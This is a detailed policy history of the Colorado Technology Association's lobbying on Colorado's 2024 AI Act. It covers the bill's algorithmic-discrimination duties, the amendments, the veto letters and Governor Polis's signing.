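# The Colorado Technology Association's lobbying on Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205

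## What was SB 24-205, and what is the Colorado Technology Association?

Colorado Senate Bill 24-205, widely known as the Colorado AI Act, was the first broad US state law on artificial intelligence systems that make or influence important decisions about people. The legislature passed it on 8 May 2024, four weeks after its introduction, and Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" on 17 May. The Colorado Technology Association (CTA), the state's main technology trade group, had lobbied to amend the bill and wrote to Polis about it the day before he signed.

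### The law as enacted

The act mainly targeted algorithmic discrimination. *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) defines this as the use of an AI system that results in unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a trait such as age, race, sex or disability. The Colorado Sun (2024) pointed out in its report on the signing that the discrimination did not have to be intentional.

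Most of the duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A decision is consequential if it materially affects whether, or on what terms, a Colorado resident gets any of eight things: education, employment, a financial or lending service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or a legal service. To be a substantial factor, a system only has to produce output that assists in the decision and is capable of altering the outcome, so a score that a loan officer reads before deciding would normally be enough.

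The act imposed duties on developers, who make or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, who use high-risk ones. Both had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If a company carried out the act's more specific duties, a court would assume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise (a "rebuttable presumption").

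Suppose a Pueblo resident applies for a car loan from an online lender with 200 employees, which bought its credit-scoring system from a software company. Under the act, the software company is the developer and the lender is the deployer. The developer has to give the lender a description of the system's foreseeable uses and known harmful uses, a summary of the training data, the system's known limitations and risks of discrimination, and an explanation of how it evaluated the system. The lender has to run a risk management program, and the act names a federal framework and an international standard as benchmarks for it. The lender also has to complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's purpose, inputs, outputs, and performance, as well as the risks of discrimination and the steps taken against them. It has to repeat the assessment at least once a year and within 90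 days of a substantial modification.

The applicant does not receive that assessment. Before the decision, she gets a notice that a high-risk system will make it or help make it. The notice includes a plain-language description of the system and the lender's contact details.

The lender then declines the loan. It must give her the principal reasons, including how and to what degree the system contributed to the decision, what type of data the system processed, and where the data came from. If the score was based on someone else's unpaid debt, she must have a chance to correct the record. She can also appeal, and the appeal must allow for human review if that is technically feasible. She doesn't have to allege discrimination, because the right to appeal covers any adverse consequential decision. CTA would single out this feature in its letter to Polis.

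If the lender later discovers that the system has been discriminating against applicants of one ethnic group, it must notify the attorney general without unreasonable delay and within 90 days. If it also sends the developer a credible report, the developer has up to 90 days to disclose the risk to the attorney general and every other known deployer.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and violations counted as deceptive trade practices under the state's consumer protection law. The applicant could not sue under the act, but she kept any claims she had under other laws. The act did not give companies a fixed time to fix a violation before the attorney general could bring a case (a "cure period"). A company did have a defense if it had found and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework.

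It matters that the lender in this example is not a bank, because banks and credit unions counted as fully compliant if a state or federal regulator examined them under AI rules at least as strict as the act's. Insurers had a similar exemption under Colorado's insurance law. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program and the impact assessment under certain conditions, but they still had to give a declined applicant the notice, the reasons and the appeal. Companies also had to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, such as a chatbot, unless that would be obvious to a reasonable person. This duty was not limited to high-risk systems.

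All these duties were to begin on 1 February 2026. Lawmakers replaced the act that year with SB 26-189, which moved from comprehensive risk management toward documentation, notices and consumer rights, according to *AI regulatory roundup* (2026).

### The association

CTA dates from 1994 and is a 501(c)(6) organization, the federal tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. It represented more than 300 technology companies when the bill was signed, according to The Colorado Sun, and now claims more than 400 members on its page *Member Connections & Thought Leadership*. The tax data in Siviq's *Colorado Technology Association* show two classes of membership for organizations and one for individuals. The organizations include public bodies and nonprofits as well as businesses, so "technology companies" describes the membership only loosely.

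Brittany Morris Saunders was CTA's president and chief executive in 2024. She started on 11 December 2023, four months before the bill appeared, after serving as head of community affairs at Amazon, as BizWest reported in *Colorado Technology Association appoints new CEO* (2023). Earlier she had been president of Sewald Hanfling, a Denver consulting firm that CTA now lists on its *About* page as its government affairs consultant. Adams Price chaired CTA's board, which had 40 voting members. Another director, Jon Nordmark of the software company Iterate.ai, testified for CTA on the bill.

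The association is small, with 11 employees and revenue of about $2.07 million in 2024, according to Siviq. Nearly 99% of that revenue was program service revenue, which is income from its own activities, and it reported no contributions or grants. Cause IQ's *Program areas at CTA* lists its largest activities as a Women in Tech conference, its membership operations, and a yearly summit with an awards ceremony. Event services made up about a quarter of its spending in 2024. Lobbying is therefore one of several CTA activities, and not obviously the largest.

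CTA lobbies in three ways. It holds a Tech Day at the Capitol, where member companies meet policymakers. It has a Policy Council to educate policymakers on the sector's behalf. It also hires outside lobbyists. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that a firm named Capitol Solutions registered for CTA on SB 24-205 on 18 April 2024, eight days after the bill was introduced, with the position "amending", meaning that CTA wanted changes. This is hard to reconcile with Siviq's data for the same year, which have a "yes" beside "in-house lobbying only", but the registration is better evidence of who worked on this bill.

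CTA describes itself as a champion for "technology companies of all sizes", and its Policy Council includes some very large ones. The council's roster on CTA's *Advocacy* page has about 70 names, among them employees or lobbyists of Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Salesforce and Workday. It also includes a county sheriff's office and a school district. This is the current roster, so it doesn't show who shaped CTA's position in 2024. But several people on it worked on SB 24-205 that spring for their own employers, so the biggest companies did not depend on CTA to be heard. FastDemocracy lists Ana Martinez of Meta, Joe Dooley of Google and Elizabeth Peetz of Comcast as "amending".

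### The other CTA

The Consumer Technology Association, a national trade group with the same initials as the Colorado Technology Association, also lobbied on the bill. Its lobbyists registered as "opposing" on 23 and 24 April 2024, while the Colorado group's lobbyists registered as "amending". After the bill passed, the Consumer Technology Association, the US Chamber of Commerce and the industry group Chamber of Progress wrote to Polis asking for a veto, as The Gazette reported in *Organizations urge Colorado governor to veto AI bill*.

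A year after the signing, Shapiro (2025), the Consumer Technology Association's chief executive, wrote to Polis to ask for a delay of the law and called his organization "CTA" throughout. A statement about Colorado's AI law from "CTA" may therefore come from either group. From here on, "CTA" means the Colorado Technology Association.

### The sponsors and the calendar

Senator Robert Rodriguez, a Denver Democrat and the Senate majority leader, introduced the bill. He first won election to the Senate in 2018, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *AI Algorithms and Accountability* (2026), and had already worked on the state's data privacy law. He was the only sponsor of SB 24-205 when the Senate Judiciary Committee heard it on 24 April, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. A Senate calendar for 30 April, which Colorado Capitol Watch (2024) reproduces, still listed "(None)" for House sponsors.

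Two Democrats, Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, then sponsored the bill in the House. They presented it to a committee on 4 May, the day after it arrived from the Senate, and each explained one of the two amendments that the committee adopted that evening. Rutinel, who sat on the committee, also made the motion that sent the bill to the full House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024). Titone and Rutinel may have been involved before the published calendar listed them, but a lobbyist who relied on it would have learned who the House sponsors were at most four days before the only House committee hearing.

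The dates and votes below come from the bill's official page, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Third reading is a chamber's final vote on a bill. The Senate had to vote a second time because the House had changed the text.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Introduction in the Senate | |
| 24 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 3–2 |
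| 3 May | Senate, third reading | 23–11 |
| 4 May | House State, Civic, Military, & Veterans Affairs Committee | 7–4 |
| 8 May | House, third reading | 41–22 |
| 8 May | Senate, repassage with the House amendments | 28–7 |
| 17 May | Governor's signature | |

The first committee vote followed party lines, but later votes did so less strictly. About half a dozen Democrats joined most Republicans in voting against the bill in the House, while only six Republicans and one Democrat opposed it in the last Senate vote, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Senate opposition had fallen from 11 votes to seven in five days. 8 May was also the last day of the session, so a bill that had not passed by then would have had to start again in 2025.

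### The Connecticut bill

Much of the text that CTA was trying to change also appeared in Connecticut's Senate Bill 2. Rodriguez had worked with James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, on matching language for that bill and SB 24-205. Maroney chaired the steering committee of a multistate group of lawmakers on AI policy, and Rodriguez sat on it, as Polonetsky (2025) notes in *FPF Clarifies Non-Partisan State Work*. Rodriguez told the Judiciary Committee that he wanted the start of a national guideline, so that each state would not set its own rules.

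Colorado's bill and Connecticut's had matching rules for businesses, though The Sum & Substance slightly overstated the match by calling the bills identical. Connecticut's would also have made it a crime to spread deceptive synthetic media in elections or intimate synthetic images without consent, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), by the business group CBIA. Colorado's act has no such provisions. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that the Colorado bill had its origins in model legislation by a human resources software company. Workday, which sells such software, told the paper that it had engaged with lawmakers in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado.

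Changes tended to appear in Connecticut first and in Colorado a week or two later, so Colorado groups had to read Connecticut's amendments to learn what was coming. Sixteen organizations complained about this to Polis on 24 May in a joint letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). Neither CTA signed it, and the signatories had an interest in making the process look bad, but the record supports them on this point. The amendment that Rodriguez offered on 24 April carried over revisions from Connecticut, whose Senate passed its own bill that night by 24 to 12.

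Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, a Democrat and former businessman, did not want his state to be the first to regulate AI. "You shouldn't have one state doing it," he said in remarks reprinted by Fortune (2024), suggesting that governors act together instead. The speaker of the Connecticut House, Matt Ritter, had told reporters in April that he was open to calling a vote unless the administration openly threatened a veto, according to Connecticut Public (2024). Lamont threatened one in the last days of the session, and the House never voted on the bill. *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov’s veto threat*, from Pluribus News, reports that the bill died on Tuesday 7 May, the same night the Colorado House gave SB 24-205 preliminary approval.

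Rodriguez could now drop his bill or let Colorado act alone. Some people, including officials in Polis's administration, wanted him to settle for a task force. He went ahead with the bill, and the House and Senate took their final votes the next day.

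## What did the association ask lawmakers to change, and what changed?

CTA wanted lawmakers to amend SB 24-205. The Colorado General Assembly lists nine amendments adopted between 24 April and 8 May 2024. Some removed duties that technology companies disliked, while others gave consumers new rights. It is hard to tell which amendments CTA influenced, because the published accounts of the hearings include its position but not its arguments.

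### The lobbying register

Colorado lobbyists register a position on a bill separately for each client, so "amending" was CTA's own position and not simply its lobbyists' view of the bill. On 18 April, Capitol Solutions registered as "amending" for CTA and as "opposing" for the Northern Colorado Legislative Alliance, a business group. Other firms did the same. Brandeberry McKenna opposed the bill for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association, but sought amendments for Uber and the Colorado Hospital Association.

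FastDemocracy's copy of the register has hundreds of rows, but it lists clients once per lobbyist and repeats some rows many times. About 50 different clients registered as "amending" at some point, and about 15 as "opposing". The only client to register as "supporting" was Consumer Reports, which did so on 1 May.

CTA sought to amend the bill, which was the usual position for the technology industry. TechNet, a national network of technology executives, registered as "amending" on 16 April, and Google and Microsoft did so on 19 April. Salesforce, Instacart and Expedia also sought amendments. Most of the business opposition came from general business groups, including the Denver Metro, South Metro Denver and Westminster chambers, and the US Chamber of Commerce joined them on 7 May. However, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce sought amendments, and the Consumer Technology Association opposed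 the bill.

This split may have arisen because large technology companies expected some law of this kind and preferred to shape it. The Colorado Sun reported that Microsoft and IBM supported the Connecticut bill. A local chamber, whose members would mostly be deployers, had less to gain from a uniform rule for software companies.

Several clients changed their position as the bill changed. Tesla and the health insurer Cigna went from "amending" to "monitoring" on 6 May, a day after State Farm did the same. The American Federation of Teachers' Colorado branch went from "opposing" to "amending". CTA kept the same position until the listing ended on 30 June, more than six weeks after the signing. The amendments may not have satisfied CTA, or a lobbyist may have seen no reason to update the entry.

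### The two hearings

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 24 April. The Colorado Sun named CTA among the groups that asked for amendments, along with the attorney general's office, the ACLU and the Governor's Office of Information Technology. The four probably wanted different changes. The newspaper did not quote CTA's representative.

The newspaper quoted other people from the industry, but it did not present any of them as speaking for CTA, so their arguments are not evidence of what CTA asked for. Kyle Shannon, who runs the Denver video company Storyvine, said overregulation would put Colorado businesses at a disadvantage. Michael Boucher of Santa Technologies objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of the harm people might do with it. Kouri Marshall of Chamber of Progress argued that it was not always possible to find out what had caused a discriminatory outcome,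 or who was responsible. He wanted lawmakers to strengthen existing civil rights laws instead.

The "CTA" letter in the committee's written testimony is from the Consumer Technology Association, not the Colorado Technology Association. The consumer group objected that "reasonable care" was too vague a standard for a changing technology, and that compliance would cost small and medium-sized companies the most. The Colorado association may well have agreed, but the letter isn't evidence of its position. The same file includes a letter from the software trade group BSA (2024), which asked for specific amendments.

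CTA director Jon Nordmark of Iterate.ai and Patrick Geselbracht of the consulting firm Slalom testified for CTA before the House State, Civic, Military, & Veterans Affairs Committee on 4 May. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the hearing records that both wanted to amend the bill, but not what changes they wanted. They shared a panel with Ruthie Barko of TechNet and Michael McReynolds of the governor's technology office. The next panel began 14 minutes after theirs, so the four witnesses averaged three or four minutes each, including questions from the committee.

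Of the 17 people who testified that evening, 11 wanted amendments, four were opposed, one was neutral and one was in favor. Those who wanted amendments included Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber and witnesses for banks, property insurers, hospitals and the ACLU. The opponents included the Denver Metro Chamber and two labor representatives, Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO and Alejandra Beatty, who represented the Boulder Area Labor Council and the Alphabet Workers Union.

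The summary does not give the unions' reasons, but they probably differed from those of the chambers, since worker and consumer advocates had criticized the bill as too weak. The Center for Democracy & Technology told the Senate committee that companies could escape the bill by having a person rubber-stamp a system's recommendations. It also asked for independent audits and a right for consumers to sue. Rodriguez was used to criticism from both sides from his work on the state's privacy law.

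The main alternative to amending the bill was to study the subject first. In April McReynolds told the Senate committee that his office would be happy to support a task force where industry and others affected would work out a bill together. He pointed to the state's privacy laws as a precedent. He also worried that Colorado might get ahead of federal rules, and that a sensible regulation might soon become obsolete. Rodriguez preferred to pass a framework with a delayed start, so that lawmakers could use the 2025 session to fix any problems.

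McReynolds's office asked for amendments at both hearings, yet it would have been content with a task force and no regulation that year. The label "amend" therefore reveals little about CTA's aims. CTA could have wanted a few repairs, a much weaker bill, or a different bill in a later year. Its objections are better documented in its 16 May letter to Polis, but lawmakers had finished the text by then.

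### How the text changed

The first two amendments, L.001 and L.003, each replaced the whole bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee adopted L.001 without objection on the evening of 24 April (Colorado General Assembly, *Vote Summary*, 2024). The full Senate adopted L.003 on 2 May and L.005 on 3 May. The House committee adopted L.006 and L.007 on 4 May. The full House adopted L.010, L.011 and L.013 on 7 May and L.014 on 8 May.

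The table tracks six provisions through the introduced bill, the two replacement texts and the act. The last column compares the act with the introduced bill from the point of view of the companies it covered.

| Provision | Introduced, 10 April | L.001, 24 April | L.003, 2 May | Act | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of algorithmic discrimination | "materially increases the risk" | Same | Same | "results in" | Eased |
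| Duties on general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, but fewer | None | None | Eased |
| 60-day cure period | Until 30 June 2026 | Until 30 June 2026 | None | None | Tightened |
| Right to appeal | None | Yes | Yes, with a burden on the consumer | Yes, without that burden | Tightened |
| Small-business exemption | None | None | Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Eased |
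| Start of the main duties | 1 July 2025 | 1 October 2025 | 1 February 2026 | 1 February 2026 | Eased |

As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which an AI system materially increased the risk of unlawful differential treatment or impact. A hiring tool that was likely to mark down older applicants could have met this definition before it had kept anyone from being hired. Under the act, the tool's use has to result in unlawful treatment or impact. This change helped companies less than it may seem, because they still had to use reasonable care against foreseeable risks of discrimination.

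The new wording appears in *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), the bill text that followed the House committee's hearing. That text combines amendments L.005, L.006 and L.007, so the change came from one of them, between 3 and 4 May. The House committee adopted L.007 without objection and L.006 by 10 votes to 1.

The introduced bill covered general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It required their developers to document training and testing, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a detailed summary of the training content. It exempted some open-source models. It also required developers to mark synthetic images, audio and video so that people could detect them. The *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (L.001) kept a shorter version of these duties. For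 example, developers no longer had to disclose how many parameters a model had or explain its key design choices. The *Senate Floor Amendment* (L.003) removed the duties on general-purpose models and the requirement to mark synthetic content. This was probably the largest concession to companies that build such models.

The loss of the 60-day cure period mattered less than it appears to in the table. Prosecutors would have had to offer the 60 days only if the attorney general or a district attorney decided that a chance to cure was warranted, and only through June 2026. If lawmakers had kept that end date and still moved the start to February, the requirement would have lasted five months.

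In return, L.003 no longer required companies that discovered their own violations to have fixed the problem before they could use the defense. The act restored that requirement.

Amendment L.001 introduced the right to appeal, and amendment L.003 weakened it in two ways. Companies did not have to offer an appeal when it was against the consumer's interest, for instance because delay might endanger the consumer's life. Consumers also had to show a material error or omission to get human review. The act kept only the first limit, so the appeal requirement became more demanding for companies again in the last days of the session.

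The small-business exemption in L.003 covered only deployers. A software company with ten employees that built a hiring tool still had all the duties of a developer. This matters because the association's members include software companies. The clause also mistakenly listed itself among the subsections that did not apply to small deployers.

Two other changes in L.001 brought more systems under the bill. The introduced version treated an AI system's output as a "substantial factor" only if it was a key factor in a person's decision. L.001 replaced that test with the broader one used in the final act. It also removed an exemption for systems that perform a preparatory task before a decision. That exemption might have excluded many tools that rank or filter applicants.

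L.003 went partly in the opposite direction. It removed criminal justice and essential utilities from the list of consequential decisions and added the special rules for banks and insurers. It also removed district attorneys' enforcement power, leaving enforcement to the attorney general alone. But it let the attorney general demand a company's documents without an investigation and write rules on more subjects. The attorney general's department, which had asked for amendments in April, was neutral at the House hearing two days later.

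At least one of the last four amendments expanded what developers must disclose. After the House committee hearing, the bill still required a general statement of a system's intended uses. The act requires developers to disclose the system's reasonably foreseeable uses, which can include uses they never intended, and its known harmful uses.

### Where the changes came from

L.001 carried over revisions from the Connecticut bill, so those changes are hard to credit to any Colorado lobbyist, including CTA's, who had registered only six days earlier.

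The removal of the duties on general-purpose models also seems to have started in Connecticut. BSA asked Colorado's senators to strike them and follow the version of the Connecticut bill released on 23 April. A day later, L.001 kept the duties, but L.003 removed them the following week. CTA may have made the same request, but Colorado lawmakers already had a reason to drop the duties if they wanted the two bills to match.

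Not every revision from Connecticut helped industry. The Center for Democracy & Technology recommended Connecticut's broader definition of "substantial factor", and L.001 contained a similar one. The Consumer Technology Association had complained that even the narrower definition was too broad.

BSA also wanted to remove the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, again citing the new Connecticut text, but Colorado kept that duty. BSA also asked lawmakers to limit consequential decisions to those that provide or deny a service. L.003 adopted the words "provision or denial" but kept decisions about "cost or terms", so a decision to offer a loan at a worse interest rate still counted.

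Documents link some of the text more closely to consumer advocates than to CTA. In testimony, the Center for Democracy & Technology proposed a list of facts that companies should give people before a decision, including the personal attributes a system measures, its logic and key parameters, its data sources, and the results of the latest impact assessment. L.001 contained almost the same list. The testimony and the amendment have the same date, so the language must have reached the drafters earlier or come from a shared source. L.003 then cut most of the list and instead gave consumers an explanation after an adverse decision and a chance to correct their data, both of which the center had also requested.

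The origin of the original text is also disputed. Matt Scherer's claim that it descended from a software company's model legislation is detailed in the center's written testimony, which lists him as its contact. According to the testimony, the company was Workday, and key parts of the first three sections matched Workday's model "almost verbatim". The testimony also said that the Connecticut working group behind the legislation had four members from AI companies and their trade groups, but none from unions or civil rights groups.

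Workday said it had not engaged with lawmakers in Colorado, which is consistent with its absence from the lobbying register. However, the register does not capture every form of influence. BSA, whose members include Workday, is not in the register either, but it sent the committee detailed requests.

Scherer and Workday could both be right. If Connecticut's drafters used Workday's model language and Rodriguez used Connecticut's bill, the company's language could have reached Colorado's bill without a Workday lobbyist there. A technology company would then have influenced the bill before CTA registered on it. The bill as a whole would still not be an industry project, because some provisions, including those on general-purpose models, went well beyond what software companies wanted.

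CTA's influence is harder to trace. It may have influenced the new definition of algorithmic discrimination, which appeared around the time of its House testimony. But if the definition was in L.005, the Senate had adopted it the day before the testimony. If it was in L.006 or L.007, the sponsors explained those amendments about half an hour after CTA's panel ended, which left little time to write new text in response. Private meetings earlier that week could have had more effect than the testimony, but about 50 clients were asking for amendments, and many had their own lobbyists.

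The right to appeal is a clearer case, because CTA later objected to it in its letter to Polis. The Judiciary Committee added it the same evening CTA asked for amendments. The Senate limited it a week later, but the House removed the requirement that a consumer first show an error.

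## Who asked for a veto, and why did Governor Polis sign?

After the final votes on 8 May, Polis had until 7 June to sign SB 24-205, veto it or let it become law without his signature, The Gazette reported. He could no longer get the text changed. Three national groups asked him for a veto: the US Chamber of Commerce, Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association. The Colorado Technology Association sent him its own letter on 16 May, and he signed the bill the next evening.

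### The veto letters

On 7 May, before the final votes, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis to veto the bill and copied the letter to the House speaker and the Senate president. It mainly argued that lawmakers should have identified gaps in existing law before regulating. Michael Richards, who signed the letter, wrote that no one had done this analysis before the bill appeared. He also warned that the bill could keep small businesses from using AI tools that help them compete with larger ones. According to the Chamber's own report, nearly a quarter of small businesses already used AI.

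The bill had partly exempted small deployers since 2 May, which weakened the small-business argument. Richards did not mention the exemption. He also cited small firms' fear of litigation under a patchwork of state laws, though only the attorney general could sue under Colorado's bill.

Chamber of Progress (2024) wrote on 10 May, mainly about disclosure. Kouri Marshall argued that companies would have to reveal essential business information to competitors and customers, and that smaller platforms would experiment less as a result. He objected in particular to companies having to publish their AI training data on their websites. But the act only required developers to give deployers a summary of that data. Developers' public statements only had to cover the types of high-risk systems they offered and how they managed the risks of discrimination. Deployers did have to publish the nature, source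 and extent of the information they collected and used, according to the lawyers Touma and Weinert in *Colorado's AI anti-discrimination law*. The act also exempted trade secrets, which Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought was too generous to companies.

Marshall preferred to strengthen existing laws, as he had at the Senate hearing, and he now named Colorado's laws on discrimination, fair housing and equal pay. These apply whether or not a decision involved a computer.

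The Consumer Technology Association's argument is available mostly in summary. Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that the association and other opponents, including some technology companies, said the bill would inhibit innovation.

### The case for signing

Some technology companies wanted Polis to sign. Beth Rudden, chief executive of Bast AI, called the bill "pragmatic and necessary" in The Gazette. She argued that it would hold developers accountable for unethical actions and build trust in their products. Companies that agreed with her also pointed out that no comparable federal rules existed.

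Rodriguez wanted to act at once because AI was developing faster than lawmakers could write policy on it, he said in Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. In April, he had told colleagues that each year of delay would make the problem harder to unravel, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, had seen the same uncertainty as a reason to wait when he threatened a veto.

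The industry was also divided by size. Larger AI companies had "more or less been on board" with such bills, according to *Colorado becomes first state to try to regulate AI’s hidden role* (Bedayn, 2024), while a group of small Colorado AI companies feared that only the largest companies could manage the requirements. This was awkward for CTA, which represents technology companies of all sizes. Workday, a current member of CTA's Policy Council, congratulated Polis on the law and called it "a critical first step", though it agreed the law could be improved.

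### CTA's letter of 16 May

CTA shared its letter with The Colorado Sun, which quoted parts of it in its report on the signing. In the letter, CTA complained that lawmakers had "rushed" the bill and had given the industry hardly any chance to "pressure test" it or comment on it. The bill did move fast, passing 20 days after CTA's lobbyists registered. Rodriguez could answer that much of the text came from Connecticut, where outside groups had taken part in a months-long process. But that gave Colorado companies no assurance that anyone had considered their circumstances.

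CTA also complained that the definition of AI was broad enough to describe all software. The act covered any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. DLA Piper's *Colorado enacts first-in-the-nation comprehensive AI guardrails* (2024) notes that this definition closely resembles the one used by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, but leaves out autonomy and adaptability. Without them, it is harder to exclude an old program that scores rental applications by a fixed formula, unless one argues that a fixed formula does not "infer" anything.

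The broad definition mattered less than CTA's complaint suggests, because most of the act's duties applied only to high-risk systems. Almost none would have applied to a program that plans delivery routes, even if it counted as AI. The rental program is the harder case. Its owner might be surprised to fall under an AI law, but a tenant rejected because of its score has the same problem whether the score comes from a formula or a neural network.

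The letter's third complaint was that many requirements were "vague and very broad" and that no one seemed to understand how they would work in practice. Logan Cerkovnik, founder of the Denver company Thumper.ai, gave an example in Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*. His company planned to offer large language models, and he wondered whether it should automatically stop banks from uploading loan applications to them, or employers from uploading resumes. He feared liability if a customer misused a general-purpose tool. The attorney general could settle some of these questions by writing rules, and Rodriguez presented this rulemaking as another chance for companies to be heard.

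It is unclear whether CTA asked for a veto. The Colorado Sun does not report that it did. The Gazette and DLA Piper both name the three national groups as asking for one, but neither names CTA, whose registered position was still "amending". CTA may still have asked, since DLA Piper's list is explicitly partial. Because the legislature had adjourned, the letter's objections could have been meant to support a veto or to prepare for a revision in 2025.

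### The argument about appeals

CTA's remaining objection concerned the right to appeal. Suppose a 58-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job at a Grand Junction trucking company with 300 employees. Software scores all 400 applicants, and a recruiter interviews the top ten. The bookkeeper is not among them, and the company tells her the principal reason is that the software gave a lot of weight to recent experience with a particular accounting program. That criterion may be sensible, or it may be a stand-in for age if the software learned from the records of a young workforce. She cannot tell which because she cannot compare the scores of older and younger applicants.

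CTA likewise assumed that consumers would not know whether a decision resulted from algorithmic discrimination, and argued that they could therefore appeal any decision they disliked "simply because it was adverse". CTA read the act correctly here. All 390 applicants the trucking company rejected could appeal, and the act's exceptions for technical feasibility and the consumer's best interests would not help the company much, since a recruiter can read an application.

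CTA said this would burden companies and discourage developers from doing business in Colorado. If most of the 390 appealed, the recruiter would be reading the applications that the software was supposed to screen for her. But the burden depends on how many people would appeal and how thorough the reviews would have to be, and the published parts of the letter have no figures for either. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado’s restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company for the first year under a similar California law. That figure covers compliance as a whole, so it is little help in estimating the cost of appeals.

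The effect on developers would also be indirect. The trucking company, as the deployer, has to handle the appeals. The software's developer loses revenue only if customers stop buying, or demand a lower price because using the product now takes extra work.

The main reply to CTA is that people who cannot see inside a system need some way to contest its results. Rumman Chowdhury, then the US State Department's AI envoy, told Bedayn that people have "no visibility" into whether the algorithms work or discriminate. Christine Webber, a civil rights attorney who brought a class action over software that scored rental applicants, said that existing laws fail if people cannot get at least some basic information. Neither was answering CTA's letter, but both started from the same premise as CTA. The bookkeeper could almost never appeal if she first had to show discrimination.

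Amazon, for example, once worked on a hiring tool that was trained on old resumes, most of them from men, and marked down those that contained the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the project. A woman rejected by such a tool could not have learned why from her own resume. The narrower appeal in the Senate's version of the bill would not have helped her much either, because it required a consumer to show a material error or omission, and all the information the tool had about her could have been accurate.

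Still, an appeal is a poor way to detect discrimination. The recruiter who rereads the bookkeeper's application sees one case, while any bias would lie in the pattern across hundreds. Chowdhury wanted accredited independent organizations to test algorithms directly. An appeal just gets a person to look at the application and perhaps correct an ordinary mistake. CTA was therefore right that the remedy reached well beyond discrimination. Whether that was a defect depends on whether people should get a human review whenever an algorithm contributed to their rejection.

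### The signing statement

Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 without a ceremony. His press release, reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Colo. Gov. Polis Takes Action on Bills* (2024), lists it among the bills he signed "administratively" and links to a signing statement. He vetoed six other bills the same day, on subjects from construction wages to youth sports.

Polis criticized SB 24-205 so severely in his statement that the R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* compared the statement to a veto notice. Richards (2024), who had signed the US Chamber's letter, made the same comparison in June.

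Polis wrote that the law imposed "a complex compliance regime" on "all developers and deployers" of AI in the state, and that its exceptions for small companies were narrow. According to The Sum & Substance, he singled out the reports that developers had to give deployers and the attorney general, the notices that deployers had to give consumers, and the appeals process. "All developers and deployers" was an exaggeration, because most of these duties applied only to high-risk systems.

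Polis also objected that the law regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". He wrote that laws against discrimination generally prohibit intentional conduct, and he asked the legislature to reexamine the point before 2026. He overstated the contrast, because federal employment law has also covered practices with an unjustified discriminatory effect, whatever the employer intended, since a 1971 Supreme Court decision. The act applied only to differential treatment or impact that was "unlawful". R Street praised Polis's objection but also argued that oversight of AI should focus on actual outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with an objection to regulating results.

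Polis also warned that state-by-state regulation could "tamper [sic] innovation and deter competition in an open market." He wanted Congress to adopt "a needed cohesive federal approach" that would preempt the varied burdens of state laws, including laws like the one he was signing. If Congress did not act, he wanted the state legislature to amend SB 24-205 in line with evidence-based recommendations.

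Finally, Polis asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect, so that it would not hold back new technologies in Colorado. He wanted them to consider the effect of having a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI. Chamber of Progress had raised much the same issue a week earlier.

### Why he signed anyway

In his statement, Polis said the law's guardrails, its limitations and the "long timeline for implementation" were "adequate for me to sign this legislation today", according to Colorado Newsline. He also credited the sponsors with trying to prevent discrimination and protect consumers, and hoped that his signature would further a national conversation.

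The delay before the law took effect seems to have mattered most to Polis. Earlier in May, amid speculation about a veto, he had told reporters that it would leave "ample time for any improvements", The Colorado Sun reported. His office made the same point when it announced the signing. A separate bill, HB 24-1468, also gave him something close to the task force that his administration had wanted in place of regulation. It enlarged an existing legislative task force from 15 to 17 members and widened its mission to AI and bias in technology. Before the signing, his spokesperson told IAPP that he appreciated the task force, which was to review the law and propose changes.

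Polis counted on two years, but the law was to take effect in less than 21 months. Colorado's regular session runs from January to May, so the legislature had only one full session, in 2025, to make the improvements. Signing also strengthened Rodriguez's bargaining position. After a veto, he would have needed a majority to pass a new bill. Instead, anyone who wanted a weaker law needed a majority to change it, or the original would take effect on 1 February 2026. Four weeks after the signing, the governor, the attorney general and lawmakers were already promising business leaders a revision, according to The Colorado Sun.

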